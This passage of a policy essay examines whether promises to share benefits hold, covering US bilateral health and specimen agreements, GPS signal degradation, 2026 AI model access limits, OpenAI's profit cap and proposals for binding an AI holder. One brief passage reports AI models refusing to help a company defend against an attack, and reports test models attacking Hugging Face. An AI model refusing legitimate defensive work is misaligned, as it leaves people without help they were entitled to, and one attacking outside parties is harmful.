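The United States now states this motive openly. The State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) calls health aid "a strategic mechanism to further our bilateral interests around the world" and discusses how to use it to compete with China. Under the strategy, the United States negotiates a separate agreement with each country, and 36 had signed by 19 November 2026, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. The agreements with published totals come to at least $26.7 billion, mostly over five years, of which recipients are to pay roughly 40 percent. The Center for Global Development's *Where the Trump Administration's Global Health Agreements Stand* finds that signatories face an average cut of 58 percent in U.S. funding from the 2024 level.

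Some countries also signed a second agreement, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) would require a country to start sharing a sample or its genetic data within five days of an American request. The United States could then pass the material to as many as ten American companies or institutions. If one of them developed a product "primarily" from that material, the United States would, if funds allowed, rank the country's request for the product "immediately behind" its own domestic need. It would also try to get the country a price no higher than the American one.

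The suggested term of the sharing agreement is 25 years. The country can end it with a year's notice, but only after the main health agreement has ended, and the United States may keep using any samples it already has. The country could lose health aid if it fails to share. If the United States fails to deliver a product, the country can ask for consultations, but the text provides for no court or arbitrator.

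At least eleven countries had signed a specimen agreement by July 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026), which examined seven of the texts. Most of the wording came straight from the model agreement. The versions signed by Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique require the United States to tell them when it passes a sample on, but drop the limit of ten recipients. Kenya signed the health agreement but says it did not sign a specimen agreement, as Devex reported in *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*.

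Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia rejected the American terms, mainly over demands for sensitive health data (Cullinan, *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, 2026). Zimbabwe's government objected that it would supply the raw material for new medicines with no assurance of getting them in a crisis. The American ambassador then announced that US health programmes in Zimbabwe would end in September 2026 "with Zimbabwe's decision to decline" the agreement (ZimLive, *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU*, 2026).

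Zambia held out and got better terms. In October its health minister said the revised deal, worth $3.6 billion including Zambia's own spending, did not require the country to share specimens or individual health data (Zimba 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*).

### The case for and against the agreements

The State Department argues that the old system wasted money and left countries dependent. By its figures, less than 40 percent of American health aid paid for frontline supplies and health workers, and the rest went to technical assistance, management and overheads. It wants recipients to take over their own programmes, and it wants a surveillance system that can detect an outbreak within seven days. Max Primorac of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the strategy "a breath of fresh air" (Michigan Public, 2025). The Center for Global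 Development is more critical but accepts that asking recipients to share the cost can be good policy.

Fast access to samples also benefits everyone, because nobody can design a test for a virus they haven't seen. The model agreement leaves a country free to share the same samples with WHO.

Critics reply that the country gets very little in return. Public Citizen points out that many vaccines combine material from several strains, so the United States could argue that no single country's sample was the "primary" source. Companies that receive samples through the United States would also owe nothing under the contracts that African governments are demanding in the WHO talks. Some of those governments have signed specimen agreements, which weakens their position in the talks.

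Countries also face pressure to sign bilateral health agreements with the United States. Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* recounts a New York Times report that American officials had tied a $1 billion health package to access to Zambia's minerals. It also quotes a leaked State Department memo in which officials recommended "demonstrating willingness to publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, told Lerner and Barry-Jester (*Digital Colonialism*, 2026) that his country had to choose between exploitation and death.

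The defence is stronger for the health funding than for the specimen clauses. A government can pay for nurses and HIV drugs without taking a 25-year claim on samples, and the United States evidently decided it could do that in Zambia. The promise to put recipients behind "domestic need" is at least candid, because unlike the American swine flu pledge of 2009, it puts Americans first from the start. That also makes it easy to keep and nearly worthless in a shortage.

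### When a friend becomes a rival

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier would lose 40 by building a reactor for an ally and 50 by breaking its promise to build it: 30 in the ally's future cooperation (*F* in the earlier rule) and 20 in legal penalties and reputation. The supplier delivers because that is the smaller loss. Then the ally changes sides and has no cooperation left to withdraw, so *F* falls to zero. The supplier also now expects the reactor to strengthen an enemy, which raises its loss from delivering to 70. It stops work, although nothing is scarce and the legal penalties are unchanged.

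In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly promised China a sample atomic bomb, far more than any supplier offered under Atoms for Peace. By June 1959 the two governments were quarrelling, and the Soviet Union was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain. It refused to send the bomb, and the next year it withdrew its experts from China, including those working on civilian projects.

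The United States did much the same to Iran. It signed a nuclear agreement with the Shah's government in 1957 and supplied a research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967. After the 1979 revolution it stopped supplying fuel, and Iran eventually bought replacement fuel from Argentina. Fears about weapons can make such a cutoff more likely. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors makes the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. Miller disputes the size of that risk, but a supplier that believes in it has a strong reason to cut off any recipient it no longer trusts.

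Health aid carries no such risk, but donors also withdraw it for political reasons. The Trump administration has refused further aid to South Africa, which has more people living with HIV than any other country. Cullinan reports that the main reasons were South Africa's measures against the legacy of apartheid and its case against Israel at the International Court of Justice.

A donor can also keep delivering and ask for more. Schelling's remedy of small instalments protects both sides only if both would lose by stopping. A country whose patients need HIV drugs every day would suffer far more from a break in supply than the donor would. Under the published health agreements, recipients are expected to meet every target each year to get the full payment, and they face penalties if they spend less than promised. Only Nigeria's agreement has a provision that might let the recipient respond in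 kind if the United States falls short, according to the Center for Global Development.

Rivalry between donors gives recipients some protection. The Soviet offer to fuel Tarapur helped persuade American officials to keep supplying it in 1980, and a government that worries about Chinese influence in Africa has a reason to go on funding clinics there. But rivalry mainly helps countries where more than one power wants influence. Zambia, for example, won better terms, and it is one of the world's largest copper producers.

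### Where need decided

Influence explains much less about the other 70 percent of donated COVID-19 vaccine. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Norway and Canada sent more than 90 percent of their donations through COVAX, which divided most of its doses by formula. France and Belgium could have favoured their former colonies in Africa, as Portugal did. Some donors reserved COVAX doses for particular countries, but a donor mainly seeking influence would have had little reason to use COVAX.

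The United States has not limited its health aid to countries that sign health agreements, either. Lenacapavir is an American drug that prevents HIV with two injections a year. Think Global Health found that only half of the 24 countries due to receive it by the end of 2026 have signed an agreement. Zimbabwe got the drug despite refusing to sign, and South Africa has over half of Africa's users. One likely reason is that the United States buys the drug jointly with the Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

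Need plays some part in the health agreements, since American funding generally falls more slowly in poorer countries such as Mozambique and South Sudan. But need can't explain why yearly American funding is set to rise by 42 percent in Panama, a high-income country.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme also separates the donor from the recipient, because members pay into one fund. The Agency continued some of its projects in Iran after 2007, when the United States was the fund's largest contributor. A donor can pay less the following year, but that would also cut help to friendly countries.

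## Whether advice from an AI escapes scarcity

A government that donates vaccine has to choose which friendly countries receive it, because a dose sent to one can't go to another. A superintelligent advisor's answer could go to all of them, which is the best reason to hope that a promise to share such answers would hold better than the older promises did.

Thomas Jefferson wrote in an 1813 letter that sharing an idea is like lighting one candle from another, which takes no light from the first. Suppose an AI advisor works out how to cure malaria with a cheap drug. The advisor's holder could send the answer to every country for less than the price of one vaccine shipment, and the holder's own citizens could still use it. The United States promised vaccine doses in September 2009, but a shortage made the cost of delivering them (*C* in the earlier rule) very high. It could have kept a promise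 to share a recipe the same day. A written answer never runs short, so *C* should stay close to zero, and even a slight risk to the holder's reputation should be enough to make it share.

The argument holds if the answer already exists, the holder doesn't mind who uses it, and the recipient can put it to use.

### Each new answer uses computing power

Copying an answer takes almost no computing power, but producing a new one uses chips that could be used for another question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the holder's data centres can answer 100 hard research questions a day, and that it has promised 20 of those answers to other countries. Its own laboratories normally ask 60 questions, so it can answer them all and keep its promise. Then an epidemic begins, and its laboratories ask 150. Each foreign question the holder answers now delays one of its own, just as each dose sent abroad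 left someone at home without one.

If the holder takes all 100 places for itself, the other countries could still get some answers. Perhaps 12 of their 20 questions concern a virus that the holder is also studying, and its scientists have already asked them. The holder can publish those 12 answers without giving up any places. The other 8 questions, which might be about a cassava disease that doesn't exist in the holder's country, go unanswered. A shortage of computing would therefore do most harm to countries whose problems the holder doesn't share.

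AI companies already limit how much their customers can use. When Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model to subscribers in July 2026, it let them spend only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and charged extra after that (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A later version costs $40 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, or $80 for answers that arrive up to 2.5 times as fast (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If a research question took 50 million tokens, an invented figure, the answer would cost $2,000, or $4,000 at the faster speed. A company might set such terms simply to earn more, so they don't prove a shortage. But customers who pay double are paying to be served sooner, much as rich countries paid vaccine makers for earlier doses.

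Computing gets cheaper, so a question that is too expensive to answer this year may be affordable next year. This suggests that other countries would get answers late rather than be refused them, as with vaccine. But donors released vaccine once they had enough for their own citizens, who each needed only a few doses. A country with a superintelligent advisor may always have another question worth asking, so it might never have spare computing to share.

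### Answers that are worth more when rivals lack them

Suppose the advisor finds a cheaper way to make fertiliser. One company would earn an extra $300 million a year as the method's only user, but just $50 million once its competitors had it too (both figures are invented). Publishing the method would therefore cost that company $250 million a year, even though copying it costs nothing. *C* includes the advantage that the holder gives up by sharing, which can be nearly all of *C* for a non-rival good.

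Governments apply similar reasoning to computing. The United States already restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on such chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from getting round the existing limits through third countries.

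The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before switching them to Chinese use. The firm describes the broader American effort as an attempt to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing they need for frontier AI, for both civilian and military purposes.

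The United States had never promised China this computing, so the rule breaks no promise to share, but it does show how far a holder's control can reach. Washington can stop a data centre in Malaysia from selling computing to a company in Beijing, even if both want the deal, because it controls the supply of chips. The same rule formally scrapped an export control on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) that officials had already said they would not enforce. Chips are more practical to control than files because they have to be shipped and are rival goods, meaning one party's use of a chip limits another's.

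### How the United States shared GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the closest precedent for a shared advisor. One person's use of its signals does not limit anyone else's, but the United States, which runs the system, can deny people access.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. President Ronald Reagan responded by offering GPS to civil aircraft of every country once the system was ready, and the United States later confirmed that the service would be free. It kept that promise, but for most of the 1990s it deliberately gave civilians a less accurate signal than its own forces got.

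A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a timing error of 300 billionths of a second makes the measured distance wrong by about 90 metres. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast slightly false data, and only receivers with American military keys could remove the error. The policy was meant to protect military operations, according to AFP's *Clinton Okays More Accurate GPS Service* (2000). *President orders elimination of 'fudge factor' in satellite positioning system* (Jackson, 2000) reported that civilian equipment could place its user only to within 100 yards under the policy, compared with 20 yards after it ended.

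The policy never worked very well. During the Gulf War the United States switched it off because American troops had too few military receivers and were using civilian ones. Surveyors and ships got round it by using ground stations at known positions, which could measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, so one part of the government was counteracting another's policy.

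According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a 1996 presidential directive aimed to end the degradation of the civilian GPS signal by 2006, with yearly reviews from 2000. President Bill Clinton ended it on 1 May 2000, after the first review. In the White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States’ Decision to Stop Degrading*, he said that this would have minimal impact on national security, and that the United States had shown it could deny the signal in a particular region if its security was threatened. A better signal also had commercial value. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years.

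After the attacks of 11 September 2001, sixteen months after it stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, the United States said it had no intention of doing so again. It has kept the signal at full accuracy since, including during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2007 it decided to stop buying satellites capable of degrading the signal. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* presented this as a commitment to users around the world who counted on the free service. Twenty-six years of full accuracy is one of the best records of any promise to share, and the promise held despite security fears, the kind of pressure that stopped the fuel supply to Tarapur.

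I think two things about GPS explain most of this record, and an advisor would probably lack the second.

American forces could jam the civilian GPS signal around a battlefield, so they gave up little by leaving it accurate elsewhere. The signal reaches every receiver in view of a satellite, so degrading it for an enemy would also have degraded it for American airliners, farmers and phones. By contrast, the holder of an AI advisor would probably give each user an account, and could then cut off one country without disrupting anyone else's access.

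Other governments still didn't want to depend on American goodwill. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, two years after the degradation ended, and spent about €10 billion on the first set of satellites for a service much like the one it already received free. China completed a global system in 2020, Russia has its own, and Japan and India built regional ones. These governments also wanted military uses and work for their own industries. The extra systems now protect ordinary users as well, because most new phones can receive signals from several of them.

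### What AI companies held back in 2026

Anthropic now offers one model at two levels of access, rather like the two GPS signals. In April 2026 it decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model's abilities had increased so much, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. A model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not given access, thought giving trusted teams a head start was a reasonable trade-off.

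Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got a version, Fable 5, less than three months later. It is the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but has filters against hacking and sensitive biology. When a filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. A less candid holder of such a model could give some countries worse answers without telling them. Those countries would find this much harder to detect than a bad GPS position, which anyone can check against a landmark.

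On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government feared that hostile users could get past the filters. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique in question had revealed only minor, known flaws, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it later reported that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and outsiders can check that claim.

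More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The US government lifted its controls four days later and Fable 5 returned worldwide, but some of Anthropic's partners at home and abroad were still waiting for Mythos 5. As with the Serum Institute in 2021, Anthropic was willing to supply foreign customers and its government stopped it. The interruption was short, perhaps partly because it also affected American customers. A company that could verify its customers' nationality would have cut off only foreigners, and the government would have received fewer complaints.

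OpenAI restricted its Astra model for similar reasons. Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group at first and planned to give more defenders access later. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

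Such limits also hinder honest users. In July, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini reports that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help responding, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

The companies have been even more guarded about certain findings. In July Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other weakened a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. This time they told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They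 argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

They did share the fact that defenders need most, that newer "post-quantum" standards don't have these weaknesses. The US government also publicly urged a faster move to those standards, which would make the weaknesses useless. A government that knew how to break other countries' codes might prefer them to keep using the old ones, but there is little sign of that motive here. The joint statement mentions no other government that received the details.

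None of these decisions broke a promise, because nobody had promised the public unrestricted hacking tools. They are better evidence that a worried holder shares first with its own government and vetted organisations, and later with the public, after removing the dangerous parts.

### What a recipient needs besides the answer

In October 2020 Moderna said it would not enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic. Afrigen, a South African company working with WHO, used the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine to make its own version in the laboratory by early 2022, without Moderna's help. Afrigen had no approved vaccine when WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. The sequence had saved it some research, but it still needed production equipment, trained staff and clinical trials.

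People can use other answers with almost no resources. A mixture of clean water, sugar and salt can save a patient with cholera from fatal dehydration, and a parent can prepare it at home. If most of an advisor's answers were like that, a promise to share them would be worth a great deal even to the poorest countries.

An advisor would also be more useful than a published recipe because it could explain each step, adapt the method to the equipment a factory already has, and work out why a batch failed. This would make skills less scarce. It could also suggest a substitute for a missing filter, but somebody would still have to make the substitute.

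The recipient also has to know whether an answer is right. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) compares the two cryptographic attacks that Anthropic published in July. Anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, but the attack on AES is harder to check. A computer can verify a proof, but human experts often have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. A health ministry would find a recommendation for a new drug harder to check than either attack, because a clinical trial can take years. Countries with few specialists would have to trust the holder or wait for someone else's results.

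### Which answers a holder would probably share

The holder is most likely to share answers that protect it too, such as how to stop an outbreak before it crosses a border or how to repair widely used software. It will want these answers for itself, so it will probably produce them even when computing is scarce, and it then loses nothing by publishing them. Where one discovery contains both a danger and a remedy, the cryptography case suggests that the holder will publish the remedy and withhold the rest.

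The country that holds the AI would probably be slow to answer questions that matter only to other countries. It has no reason to refuse a question about cassava, for example, but in an emergency it has a strong incentive to put its own questions first.

Profitable answers will probably be sold to others as products or licences. Companies have paid almost nothing into the Cali Fund for genetic data they can use free, and they are unlikely to be more generous with a discovery worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Answers that have military value or could help an attacker would go only to allies and vetted users, if they were shared at all.

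A holder can refuse to give the next answer, but it can't take back one it has already given. It therefore has reason to be cautious with anything dangerous and to prefer sharing results over teaching methods. A country that receives the formula for one drug has to come back for the next unless it has learned to design drugs itself. Nuclear suppliers behaved this way when they sold reactor fuel freely but held back enrichment technology.

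The recipient would be in a position like India's at Tarapur. The United States could not take back the reactors it had sold India, but they needed new fuel every year. Similarly, a hospital that has learned a treatment from the advisor can keep using it after the holder stops answering, until the virus changes and the treatment no longer works.

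## What AI developers and governments have promised, and what could bind them

A hospital that relies on a foreign AI for its next treatment depends on a promise to share. AI developers and governments have already made several such promises, nearly all in broad terms.

### OpenAI's charter and its cap on profits

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later recalled in a letter that many there could imagine "an oracle that could tell scientists and presidents what to do", something like a superintelligent advisor (OpenAI, 2025). Many around the company thought only a few trusted people should have such an AI.

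OpenAI's official promise was more generous. In tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its 2018 charter uses the phrase "broadly distributed benefits" and omits "evenly". OpenAI commits there to using any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter does not specify who will receive what, or when.

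A limit on investors' returns was much more exact. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). It negotiated later caps separately, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements that put the charter ahead of their returns. But OpenAI left itself free to update the arrangement "as the world changes". According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

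OpenAI scrapped the cap in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new arrangement, in which every investor holds ordinary stock and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board. The foundation received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Its first commitment is $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI risks, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft got about 27 percent and, as Fortune (2025) reported, kept its contractual access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032. The rest of humanity has no such contract and depends on OpenAI's commitment to its mission statement.

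Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually returns to its owners. Suppose the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. If OpenAI returned $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, and it now gets $130 billion. If OpenAI returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion, and it now gets $2.6 trillion plus whatever the extra shares add. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if the total is below about $1.35 trillion and worse if it is higher. A company that owned a superintelligent advisor would probably return much more than that.

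Altman wrote that the cap made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to serve its users. Investors were also applying pressure, since those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

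The need for money explains the change better than the number of competitors does, because a profit cap costs investors little if competition keeps OpenAI's profits ordinary. The cap would cost them a lot only if OpenAI got far ahead of its competitors, which is the case it was meant for.

OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Critics had argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the nonprofit had a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. The attorneys general could take OpenAI to court over its duties as a charity, whereas OpenAI had set the profit cap itself and could renegotiate it with its investors.

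OpenAI's newer promises are larger and vaguer. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", but specifies no date, price or amount of use. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published six weeks earlier, said that OpenAI must be ready to change its positions and might have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman stresses users' access to AGI and doesn't mention a range of competing providers. Under that plan, OpenAI could give everyone access to the AI and still be able to withdraw it.

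In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a different kind of promise, which was to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, even if other developers carried on. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others did not. That promise concerned safety, so dropping it is not direct evidence about whether Anthropic would share an advisor's answers. But both companies cited competitors when they removed a limit on themselves, and a developer could drop a promise to share for the same reason.

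### What governments have signed

Governments made a general promise to share science long before AI. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* recounts that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. A 1966 covenant made a similar right binding on the countries that joined it. The United States signed that covenant but never ratified it, and the covenant does not specify how much anyone must share.

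The promises about AI itself have less legal force. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution urging governments to help developing countries get access to AI. That September, governments agreed on the Global Digital Compact, which included plans for a regular UN dialogue on governing AI. Neither text is legally binding. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) says the dialogue could host talks on sharing, which means governments have so far agreed on a place to negotiate.

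### A share of extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a company commit by contract, before it became rich, to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. The rates would work like income tax brackets. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

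In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

Signing would cost a company little at first, because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of earning that much by 2060. (Their stated discount rate of 10 percent a year gives closer to $1 billion.) They argue that American courts would let a company sign, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost when the company makes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also treats joining as cheap while the windfall is remote.

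The drawback, as OpenAI's cap shows, is that a promise that costs little while the windfall is remote becomes expensive as it approaches, which gives the company a reason to get out of it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company might avoid paying through clever accounting or refuse to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written as part of a study of English law, warns that the beneficiaries might have no satisfactory remedy if a company didn't pay. No leading developer appears to have adopted the clause.

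### Sharing chips, access or money

Dennis and colleagues group proposals by whether the holder would share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money. Clare, Manning and Dennis give examples in a summary of the study. A government could subsidise computing for developers in poor countries, a company could charge less there, or a global fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

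Resources would give recipients the most independence but would also worry the holder's security officials most. Access is easier to arrange but leaves recipients dependent on the holder. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need, but the nearly empty Cali Fund suggests that companies won't give it voluntarily.

Sharing may also be unnecessary if the market spreads AI anyway. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open AI models hundreds of millions of times. This is a good argument about ordinary AI products, but it is less convincing for an advisor whose holder has decided not to sell its best answers.

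Two broader plans tie sharing to safety. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a study published by Oxford's AI governance centre, combines redistributing money, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Cullen O'Keefe modelled his 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", on Atoms for Peace. Its member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips and other inputs to non-members, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

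Chips for Peace gives countries a reason to join, but it would also combine a promise to share with a suppliers' club. After India's 1974 nuclear test, nuclear suppliers tightened their terms even for countries that had not tested a nuclear device. Chip suppliers could do the same, so recipients would need a guarantee against new conditions as well as a promise of supply.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen makes a more modest suggestion that the United States could offer other countries models one to three generations behind its best, monitor how they are used, limit their speed and keep the power to switch them off. Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which changes the recipient's strength relative to the giver's. Sharing older models mostly shares benefits, so a holder worried about its relative strength is more likely to agree to it.

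An old model doesn't spoil as donated vaccine did, and one that can design a malaria drug can still do so after a better model appears. But the developer decides what counts as a "generation". If three generations take three years and AI is improving quickly, recipients could fall very far behind even if the holder keeps its promise. A promise to share each model within twelve months of its first use would be much easier to check.

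### A holder that no longer needs anyone

The hardest objection to all these plans is that a holder with a decisive lead in AI may lose nothing by breaking its word. It might grow rich without trade and have no fear of sanctions. Legal penalties (*L*), reputation (*R*) and future cooperation (*F*) in the earlier rule would all shrink towards zero. Justen thinks the usual ways of making a promise credible could then stop working.

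Patell and Guest explain why spending money in advance does not solve this. An honest holder might build clinics around the world to show that it means to share, but a dishonest one would build the same clinics to keep its rivals calm until it had overtaken them, because it expects to gain even more from the delay. Money already spent doesn't change what either holder prefers to do next. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained by it.

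American policy after the Second World War is a partial test. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would continue full atomic collaboration after the war. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, Congress, largely unaware of the agreement, passed a law that ended the collaboration. Britain was a close ally whose scientists had helped build the bomb, but it could do little about the decision. The United States resumed broad cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had something to offer in return.

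One reply is that a holder gains much less by breaking a promise to share than by breaking a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, which is the kind Patell and Guest study. Withholding a malaria cure gains the holder almost nothing, while conquering its rivals may gain it an enormous amount. Cheaper computing would also make sharing easier to sustain. In an invented example, answering other countries' questions costs the holder 50 today. If computing becomes fifty times cheaper, the cost falls to 1, and a reputation worth only 2 is enough to make it share. But cheaper computing does not reduce the advantage a holder gives up when it shares a profitable or military discovery, so this reply applies mainly to medicine and farming in poor countries.

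Another reply is that a decisive lead may never come, or may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has only today's AI, but not one that is slightly behind, though it accepts that AI that keeps improving its own algorithms could open a large gap. Even a large lead may be short, as the American nuclear monopoly was when it ended after four years. A developer or government that expects to need partners again has a reason to protect its reputation, even while it is ahead.

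Both replies are reasons to expect some sharing, but neither gives recipients leverage over a government that changes its mind, as the US government did over mpox vaccine.

### Six ways to bind a holder

**Early delivery** works because the holder can't take back what it has handed over. Costa Rica received Merck's advance payments but never any royalties. An AI developer could publish a model's weights, which anyone could then copy and keep. Justen counts releasing the most advanced models' weights as sharing power, so a holder would probably publish only older ones. Early delivery also can't provide answers to diseases that have not yet appeared.

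**Escrow**, a deposit that a party forfeits if it breaks its promise, has worked between enemies. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account held by Algeria's central bank, which released the money once Iran had freed its American hostages. Iran also agreed to keep at least $500 million in another account to pay American claims, but from late 1992 it failed to replenish it. Escrow therefore suits a single exchange better than a lasting duty. Patell and Guest add that a deposit that looks huge now might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and that a strong enough depositor could take it back by force.

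**Computing capacity placed abroad** is their way to make the deposit permanent. The holder would keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The COVID-19 record supports the idea, because location decided who got vaccine more often than contracts did. But a vaccine dose works without its maker's help. Seized chips would be more like the Tarapur reactors, which stood in India but still needed American fuel and parts. The chips would be little use without the AI model, which the holder could encrypt or erase, and they would be outdated within a few years, so the host's power would lie mainly in depriving the holder of them.

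**Staged exchange** limits how much either side can lose at once. Justen suggests that China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. The United States and North Korea tried something similar in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and in return the United States and its partners were to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors by a target date of 2003. The oil often came late, and the reactors were far behind schedule when the deal collapsed in 2002 over American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea then restarted its old reactor and later tested a bomb. Because each step could be reversed, North Korea was protected from a broken promise, but the deal was also easy to leave. Staging would offer even less protection against a holder that would soon no longer need the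 other side.

**Mutual dependence** saved the fuel shipments to Tarapur in 1980, because India could retaliate. An AI holder today needs chips from Taiwan, chip-making machines from the Netherlands and customers nearly everywhere. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that India could use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand access on its own terms. Such leverage weakens as the holder finds substitutes, which a superintelligent advisor would be good at finding. Vaccine makers, for example, needed Indonesia's virus samples less once they could work from genetic sequences. Building a new chip factory would still take years, so dependence could protect recipients for a while after the holder pulled ahead.

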